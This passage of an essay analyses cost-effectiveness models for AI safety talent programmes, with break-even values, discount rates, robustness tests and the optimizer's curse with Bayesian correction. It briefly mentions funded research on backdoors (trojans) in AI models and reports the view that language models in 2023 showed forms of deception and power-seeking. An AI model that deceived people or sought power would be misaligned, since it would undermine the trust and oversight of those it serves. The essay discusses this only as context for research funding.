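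Holden Karnofsky, then at GiveWell, made a more general objection in 2011, arguing that most people who build estimates from guesses adjust them far too little towards what they would have expected before doing the calculation. Suppose the true values of projects typically differ from the average by a factor of 3, while estimates of those values are typically wrong by a factor of 30. On a logarithmic scale, about a tenth of an apparent advantage is then likely to be real, so a project that looks 1,000 times better than average should count as about twice as good.

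### The dispute over a public evaluator

No organisation does for AI safety what GiveWell does for global health. Trazzi (2025) asked in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* for public estimates, even rough ones, of how much a $10 million donation to a particular organisation would lower the risk of extinction. Dickens replied that nobody could produce such estimates with anything like GiveWell's rigour, but that rough ones were still underrated.

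Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy after working at GiveWell, argued that estimates in this field go out of date too quickly. A line of technical research can come into and go out of fashion within a few years, and an organisation that works with one political party may lose much of its expected value after an election. By contrast, one study of the kind GiveWell uses took eight years from start to publication. She also thought that few small and medium-sized donors would respond to the estimates, and that comparisons with global health depend on difficult philosophical questions, such as how much future people count.

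Her argument is strong against a permanent ranking of organisations, but weaker against studies of how past talent programmes affected their participants. A result about people who applied in 2023 doesn't become false when research fashions change, although it may become less relevant to the next cohort.

Incentives may be another obstacle. Austin of Manifund, a funding platform, suggested that large grantmakers gain little by publishing their analyses and expose themselves to criticism, and that criticising people in such a close-knit field takes a thick skin. In April 2026, Austin said that Manifund had published one analysis, of AI safety YouTubers, and had no others planned. Longview Philanthropy uses cost-effectiveness estimates when advising people who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety.

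Kidd thinks Coefficient Giving's unpublished evaluations could be better than an independent analysis. He would still like to see a GiveWell for AI safety, and would fund one if he didn't have a conflict of interest. But he thinks it would need people with deep knowledge of AI safety strategy, whom even grantmakers struggle to hire. He cited the disagreement over human feedback to show why that knowledge is needed.

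One critic replied that judging what is good for AI safety and measuring a programme's impact are separate skills, and that few people in the field have trained in the second. The critic added that evaluators can work with complex criteria if they fix them before the study begins. This seems right for outcomes such as employment or time to a first job. Fixing the criteria wouldn't settle which research is valuable, but an evaluator could publish separate results for funders with different views. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, made a similar proposal in reply to Trazzi, suggesting estimates that apply only if the reader accepts stated assumptions.

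Another commenter wanted Coefficient Giving to publish even its rough calculations for grants above $10 million. Publishing estimates has already exposed some large mistakes. Somebody from Samotsvety corrected the 33-fold error in Hazem's calculation after about six weeks. When Dickens linked to his own rough model in the Trazzi discussion, somebody familiar with the spending told him within hours that the project had cost about a tenth of what he had assumed.

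## How the chosen multipliers change the ranking

A 33-fold error in the chance of catastrophe, like the one in Hazem's calculation, changes how much good every talent programme appears to do, but not which one looks best. The same chance multiplies all of them, so it cancels when a funder divides one result by another:

result of A ÷ result of B = (m × a) ÷ (m × b) = a ÷ b

Here m is the shared multiplier, and a and b stand for everything else. Only differences between programmes can move the ranking.

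Several multipliers in the Center for AI Safety's models nearly cancel when two programmes are compared. The Trojan Detection Challenge and the scientist grant both lead to work on hidden backdoors. If a funder thinks this topic is half as relevant as the Center does, the estimate for the grant falls from 170 QARYs per $1 million to about 85 and the estimate for the contest falls from 390 to about 190, so the contest is still about 2.3 times as cost-effective. The final adjustments for productivity, staying in AI and time also lower the estimates for the undergraduate stipends and the MLSS course by about the same factor, so the stipends are about 18 times as cost-effective as the course both before and after the adjustments.

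Those adjustments do widen the gap between the student group and Atlas from 8-fold to 30-fold, because Atlas's participants are younger. A shared multiplier also matters when a funder compares a programme with something outside the model. If an hour of safety research were worth a tenth as much, the stipends would still be more cost-effective than the course, but a lobbying campaign might be more cost-effective than either.

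### Break-even values

A disputed input matters to a funder's choice only if some plausible value of it would reverse that choice. The value at which two programmes tie is the break-even value. When a programme's result is proportional to the input, the calculation is short:

break-even value = assumed value × (rival's result ÷ programme's result)

| Comparison | Input | Assumed value | Break-even value |
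|---|---|---|---|
| PhD student grant and scientist grant | Worth of a student's hour relative to a scientist's | 0.1 | 0.48 |
| Scientist grant and student group | Ability of the funded scientist | 10 | 8.5 |
| Scientist grant and MLSS | Ability of the funded scientist | 10 | Just over 1 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge and stipends | Share of research that shifts to trojans | 2% | 1.7% |
| NeurIPS social and stipends | Average gain in attendees' relevance | 0.05 | 0.0006 |

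The contest's figure ignores the small benefit from work done during the contest itself.

The PhD grant would need a role weight of 0.48, rather than 0.1, to match the scientist grant. That threshold is less demanding than it looks, because the productivity factor also marks students down for inexperience. Together, the 0.1 weight and the productivity factor make an average hour during a PhD worth about 1/32 of an hour from an equally able scientist. A student costs a tenth as much per year and does the work somewhat later, so the grants break even when the student's hour is worth about 1/7 of the scientist's. Some funders may think that the 0.1 already reflects inexperience. If they removed the productivity factor for the student, the PhD grant would rise from 35 QARYs per $1 million to about 120, closing most of the gap with the scientist's 170.

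The assumption of tenfold ability can change more of the ranking. The student group overtakes the scientist grant if the funded scientist is 8.5 times as able as average instead of 10, and nobody can measure ability that precisely. If the funded scientists and PhD students were of average ability, the scientist grant would produce 17 QARYs per $1 million and the PhD grant 3.5. Atlas would then rank between the two grants, and every other programme would beat both.

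The estimate for the social has by far the most room for error. The social would fall level with the stipends only if its effect on attendees' later research were 85 times smaller than the modellers assumed. Their assumption is equivalent to one attendee in 200 switching permanently from an irrelevant topic to research on hidden backdoors. At break-even, only one attendee in 17,000 would switch, or about one person for every 55 socials. Someone could find the published result absurd and still think that socials exceed this rate.

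The modellers' assumption about the social would be difficult to confirm. If 1% of similar researchers moved into safety each year anyway (an invented figure), that would include about three of the social's 312 or so attendees, and the modellers assume the social adds another 1.6. To detect that addition reliably, an evaluator would have to follow the attendees of about 25 socials and an equally large comparison group. A much smaller effect could be enough to justify the social, but it would be too small for any affordable study to detect.

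These values also come from changing one input at a time. If the modellers overestimated the social's effect tenfold and underestimated the stipends' effect tenfold, the social would produce 2,900 QARYs per $1 million and the stipends 3,400.

### Research now or research later

Programmes for students and for working researchers differ most in when the research happens, so the discount rate does not cancel between them. If r is the rate, then:

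value of a research year t years from now = (1 − r)^t

At the modellers' discount rate of 20%, one year of research now is worth about six years of research done eight years from now, which is roughly when a student entering the third year of an undergraduate degree would finish a PhD. At minus 20%, research becomes more valuable the later it happens, and one year of research now is worth only 0.23 of a year done eight years from now. Changing the rate from 20% to minus 20% makes the student's research about 26 times as valuable relative to research today.

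When the modellers varied the rate, the three programmes for working researchers kept the same order because they affect research that starts immediately. Lower rates helped the student programmes, and at very low rates the undergraduate stipends overtook every other programme, including the social. The student group, which includes PhD students, ranked first among the four student programmes at very high rates and joint last at very low ones.

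Two hypothetical careers show why. A mid-career researcher has 25 years of work left, while a student will start research in eight years and continue for 40. The table gives each career's value in present-day research years.

| Discount rate | Mid-career researcher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.8 | 0.16 |
| 20% | 4.5 | 0.75 |
| 0% | 25 | 40 |
| −20% | 520 | 35,000 |

The two careers are equally valuable at a rate of about 3%. The last row is implausible, because a constant rate of minus 20% makes the student's final year of research worth more than 5,000 years of research done today. People who prefer later research probably believe that its value will rise until the most dangerous systems are close and then fall, which a single rate can't represent.

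The modellers argue for a positive rate because many machine learning topics grow exponentially at first. A person who joins a topic when it has three researchers can therefore influence it far more than one who joins when it has 300. The modellers guess that mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour, would have had 20% more researchers by 2023 if it had started a year earlier. They consider even a 30% rate plausible, and add that the rate would be higher if advanced AI arrived sooner.

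This is a good argument for starting new topics early, but a weaker one for discounting all safety research at the same rate. A year's head start makes a topic 20% bigger only while the topic is still growing. If a shortage of money or supervisors limits it to 300 researchers, the head start gets it there a year sooner but makes it no bigger after that. Someone who joins an established topic with hundreds of researchers does little to speed its growth.

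The most useful safety work may need models and concepts that don't exist yet. The modellers reply that advanced AI will probably come from deep learning, that language models in 2023 already showed forms of deception and power-seeking, and that current work on honesty, transparency and tests for dangerous capabilities should largely carry over. But they accept that safety research becomes more relevant as systems advance, and they expected this to happen with research on deception and power-seeking once people had built AI agents on language models. Both views could be right about different topics. A funder might then fund work now on problems that today's systems already show, and wait to fund the rest.

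Forecasts of automated research also affect the comparison, because automation may limit how long human researchers are needed. People MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, and both Hazem's 2026 calculation and Ryan Kidd put artificial general intelligence only a few years away. These are opinions, and none comes from a systematic survey of forecasters. If they are roughly right, though, an undergraduate who finishes a PhD in 2034 could find that AI systems already do most of the work they trained for.

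If AI systems took over all safety research in ten years, the mid-career researcher would have ten years of work left and the student only two. Even at a discount rate of minus 20%, the researcher's ten years would be worth 28 present-day years and the student's two would be worth 10. No discount rate can reverse this order, because the researcher would be working in every year that the student was. For two equally good people, the argument that a low rate favours students therefore depends on human research remaining useful for decades.

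Nobody knows when junior work will be automated, so a funder could treat automation as a constant yearly risk. A 50% chance that junior work becomes unnecessary within five years implies a risk of 13% a year, and a 50% chance within two years implies 29%. A student who starts in eight years would have a 33% chance of still finding work in the slower case and 6% in the faster one. These figures are probably too pessimistic, because the interviewees predicted that demand would fall, not disappear. Even so, someone could reject the argument about growing topics and still arrive at a discount rate near 20% because of automation risk.

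Automation may also make some people's time more valuable. If AI systems run the experiments, people who are good at choosing which ones to run could accomplish far more in an hour. That would favour programmes that train people to lead research, and make the 2023 role weights out of date. Student programmes could also adapt by helping people into useful work within months rather than after a PhD.

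### The modellers' robustness tests

The modellers tested how much their results depended on inputs they considered less contentious than relevance and the discount rate. They multiplied and divided each of these inputs by a fixed amount.

| Input | Programmes tested | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in value between scientists and other roles | Student and professional | 3.2 times |
| Fixed costs other than labour | Student | 3.2 times |
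| Staff hours | Student and professional | 1.8 times |
| Wages (changed together with staff hours) | Student and professional | 1.3 times |
| Chance of getting a job at a strong research institution | Student | 1.3 times |
| Number of researchers behind each contest entry or workshop paper | Professional | 1.8 times |
| Hours spent on each entry or paper | Professional | 1.8 times |
| Share of scientists and professors among participants | Professional | 1.8 times |

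They described the results for student programmes as "surprisingly stable" on a log scale. Among the student results, the only change of about threefold or more was the effect of the role gap on the student group.

The stability is less surprising given how small the changes were. None exceeded a factor of 3.2, but a student's hour has to become 4.8 times as valuable before the PhD grant catches up with the scientist grant. A 3.2-fold increase would bring the PhD grant to only 110, so a test of this size would miss the reversal.

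A programme's rank can also change when its estimate moves only slightly on a log scale. The contest leads the stipends by about 15%, and the scientist grant leads the student group by about 20%. Even the smallest change in the table would reverse the order of either pair if it affected only one of the two programmes. A threefold change could also put the stipends behind the scientist grant.

The professional results varied more. The modellers called the contest and the workshop somewhat stable and the social less so. Only about half of the social's roughly $5,250 budget was available for costs that depend on attendance, so higher labour costs could leave nothing to spend on attendees. Part of this effect comes from holding the budget fixed, since real organisers would probably find another few thousand dollars before cancelling. But the ranking is still sensitive to staff time. If the organisers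 had left $5,000 of their own work out of the budget, the social's true cost would be almost double and its estimated cost-effectiveness about half.

The modellers tested relevance separately, and the results were unstable. They assumed that participants start on topics with a relevance of 0, and that some move to a topic with a relevance of 100 after a student programme or 10 after a professional one. They concluded that two plausible views of relevance could give results three orders of magnitude apart for student programmes, and even further apart for professional ones.

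The range is so wide partly because people can disagree about both how many participants change topic and how much better the new topic is. A 10% chance of moving to a topic rated 100 and a 1% chance of moving to one rated 1,000 both raise average relevance by about 10. A programme that persuades few people can therefore match one that persuades many if its funder rates its topic highly enough. Much of the disagreement cancels when two programmes lead to the same topic, as the contest and the scientist grant do, but not when a course on AI governance is compared with a contest on hidden backdoors. In that case, a funder's opinion of the two topics could by itself decide which programme ranks higher.

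### How errors combine

Changing one input at a time doesn't show what happens when several are wrong. Take an estimate that is the product of four independent multipliers, each uncertain by a factor of three. This means that on a log scale, one standard deviation corresponds to multiplying or dividing by three. Multiplication becomes addition on that scale, and the variances of independent errors add up, so the standard deviation of the product is:

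σ = √4 × ln 3 = ln 9

The product is therefore uncertain by a factor of nine. If the median estimate for a programme is 170 QARYs per $1 million, the true value has about a two-thirds chance of lying between 19 and 1,500, and a 95% chance of lying between about 2 and 13,000. The error can be larger if the errors in the inputs are not independent. If one optimistic organiser overestimated each of the four inputs by a factor of three, the result would be 81 times too high.

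The average of such a distribution is much higher than its median, because a few very large values pull it up:

mean ÷ median = e^(σ² ÷ 2) ≈ 11

The programme's expected value would be about 1,900 QARYs per $1 million, although it would have only a 14% chance of doing at least that well. Two modellers with identical beliefs could therefore publish estimates of 170 and 1,900, the first by multiplying the median of each input and the second by multiplying the means. A funder who compared one programme's median with another's mean could easily choose the worse programme.

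Expected values also rise when the inputs are less certain. If each of the four multipliers were uncertain by a factor of two instead of three, the median would still be 170 but the mean would fall to about 440. Careful research that confirmed every central guess and narrowed the ranges this much would therefore make the programme look only a quarter as good. That makes sense if the research ruled out high values that had been real possibilities, but it is a serious problem if the ranges were wide only because nobody had thought about them for long, as with many of the modellers' inputs.

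The error that matters for a ranking is the error in the ratio between two programmes' estimates. If each estimate depends on four such multipliers and the two share none, the ratio is uncertain by a factor of 22. The stipends, at 340, would then have a 59% chance of really being better than the scientist grant, at 170. If they share two of the four multipliers, the uncertainty falls to a factor of nine, but that chance rises only to 62%. The social's lead over the grant is much larger, and on the same assumptions it has a 95% chance of being real even with no shared multipliers. That 95% is too high because it doesn't account for why a funder would be looking at the social in the first place.

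### Why the top-ranked programme is probably overestimated

A funder who ranks programmes and picks the highest will usually pick one whose estimate is too high. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this happens even if each estimate is unbiased, because a programme is more likely to come first when its estimate is too high by chance. The wiki entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces their example of three options that all have a true value of zero, with estimates that have a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates is too high by 0.85 on average.

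The effect on talent programmes could be large. If all seven that the Center for AI Safety evaluated were equally cost-effective, and each estimate was independently uncertain by a factor of nine, the top one would typically look about 20 times as good as it was and about 380 times as good as the worst. The published gap between the social and Atlas is about 6,200-fold. Errors of this size alone would produce a gap that large only about 7% of the time, so some of the ranking probably reflects real differences. In a 2007 correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart.

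Andrew Gelman's *The optimizer's curse* (2026) emphasises that an inflated estimate can still lead to a good choice. When all the estimates are equally reliable, the top-ranked programme is still the best choice, but the funder should expect less from it than the estimate. The choice can be wrong when some estimates are much less reliable than others.

In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2026) simulated two situations. In the first, the true effects of 30 charitable projects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per $1 million, and the evaluator's errors had a standard deviation of 50. The top-ranked project was actually the best slightly more than half the time, and its estimate was typically about 25% too high. In the second, half of the projects were speculative, with errors four times as large but true effects no better on average. A speculative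 project ranked first 93% of the time, but it usually wasn't the best. Choosing the top-ranked non-speculative project instead saved nearly twice as many lives.

A commenter on *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu with a similar conclusion, and suspects that it applies to comparisons between AI safety research and cash transfers to poor people. It could also apply to comparisons among talent programmes. The social's estimate depends on whether one or two attendees changed direction, so it could rank first because of error.

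The usual correction moves each estimate towards what a funder would have expected before seeing it, called the prior. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), the post in which Karnofsky argued that people adjust too little, weights the prior and the estimate by the inverse of their variances:

corrected value = (prior ÷ prior variance + estimate ÷ error variance) ÷ (1 ÷ prior variance + 1 ÷ error variance)

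When an estimate is a product, each value in this formula should be a logarithm. Suppose a funder expects a typical programme to be about as cost-effective as the scientist grant, at 170 QARYs per $1 million, and thinks true differences between programmes are about as large as the errors in estimating them. The two variances are then equal, and the corrected value is halfway between the prior and the estimate on a log scale. This lowers the estimate for the social from 29,000 QARYs per $1 million to √(170 × 29,000), or about 2,200.

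The table shows how the correction depends on the size of the errors, measured as standard deviations on a log scale. The weight is the share given to the estimate, and the rest goes to the prior.

| Programme | Published estimate | Errors half as large as true differences (weight 0.8) | Equally large (weight 0.5) | Twice as large (weight 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS social | 29,000 | 10,400 | 2,200 | 480 |
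| NeurIPS workshop | 3,300 | 1,800 | 750 | 310 |
| Undergraduate Stipends | 340 | 300 | 240 | 200 |
| Atlas | 4.7 | 9.6 | 28 | 83 |

The programmes rank in the same order in every column, so the ranking can change only if their estimates differ in reliability. For example, if the social belongs in the last column and the workshop in the first, the workshop is nearly four times as cost-effective. A larger difference in reliability is needed for the stipends to match the social, because the social's lowest figure, 480, is above the stipends' highest. If true differences between programmes are typically a factor of three, and the stipends' estimate is typically wrong by the same factor, the social's estimate would have to be typically wrong by a factor of about 60 for the two corrected figures to be equal.

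The prior is also open to dispute, because the 170 comes from the same set of models and is based on a scientist with ten times the average ability. With a scientist of average ability, the grant produces 17, and a prior centred on 17 would lower the social's estimate to about 700. GiveWell acknowledges that it is often unclear which group of projects should supply the prior, and that different priors can cause major disagreements.

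Gelman and others have used hierarchical Bayesian methods, which estimate the typical value and the spread of true values from all the estimates together. A crude version can use the seven published estimates, which have a typical value of about 290 (their geometric mean) and a variance of 8.7 on a log scale. If errors of a factor of nine account for 4.8 of that variance, true differences account for the remaining 3.9, and each estimate should get a weight of about 0.44. The social's corrected figure is then about 2,200 again. The agreement is a coincidence, and seven programmes are far too few for a reliable calculation, but equal variances at least seem a reasonable starting point.

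Whether the correction is made on an ordinary or a log scale can matter more than the prior. GiveWell worked through its examples on an ordinary scale, where a claim can become less persuasive as it gets bigger if its error grows with it. If the prior is 170 with a standard deviation of 170, and each estimate has a standard deviation as large as itself, the social falls from 29,000 to 171 and the stipends from 340 to 204, so the stipends rank higher. A log scale suits these estimates better, because they are products of uncertain multipliers and most of them can't be negative. But a log scale can't represent the possibility that a programme does harm, which some funders may want to include.

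Estimates are also hard to correct because, as titotal points out, evaluators rarely observe the true effects or the errors. According to titotal, errors that affect several projects in the same direction also weaken the optimizer's curse, so a correction that treats them as independent would be too large. Evaluators might also correct twice for the same problem. GiveWell does not adjust explicitly for the curse, but it multiplies the studied effect of one deworming treatment on income by 0.13 because the evidence comes mostly from a single experiment. titotal thinks a second adjustment would be a mistake. A funder could similarly reduce the social's assumed effect on attendees, which is the weakest input, and leave the well-known costs unchanged.

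### What explicit models are good for

GiveWell's post recommends combining rough estimates with other evidence and intuition, rather than letting them decide where money goes. It generally prefers a well-supported project to one with a higher but weaker estimate. For talent programmes, this would count against the social and favour any programme with a good comparison group, if one existed.

Funders who rely on intuition are still subject to the optimizer's curse, however. titotal argues that the curse applies whenever people rank options by a judgement that could be too high, including a gut feeling. A funder who chooses socials because they feel effective has still picked the top option in a ranking, even if the ranking is unwritten. Intuition may well be less reliable than a model, and it is certainly harder for anyone else to check.

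Writing down the inputs also helps people find out what they disagree about, as the Center for AI Safety hoped. Suppose one funder prefers socials, another prefers undergraduate stipends, and they disagree about how much an evening event can change people's research. The first accepts the average gain in relevance of 0.05, and the second thinks 0.01 is more realistic. Even at 0.01, the social would produce 5,800 QARYs per $1 million, far more than the stipends, so this disagreement can't explain their different choices.

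If the second funder also believes that safety research will become much more valuable as AI systems improve, and that people will still be doing it in 30 years, the stipends could rank higher. The two funders should then discuss how long human research will remain useful, and they don't need to discuss the social. Even if they can't resolve this, they will know which forecasts would change their minds.

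The models can also show which evidence is worth gathering. Gregory Lewis's *Expected value estimates you can take (somewhat) literally* (2014) argues that speculative estimates deserve larger discounts, and that this makes research to improve their accuracy more valuable. Better evidence about the social's effect could change its corrected estimate a lot, whereas a more exact figure for its catering bill would hardly change it.

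Holton sees an advantage in having the same people assess several similar programmes, because they can compare the programmes and draw more general lessons. An assessor who overestimates conversion rates by the same factor everywhere will also overestimate every programme by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. These errors no longer cancel when each programme commissions its own assessment with its own definitions.
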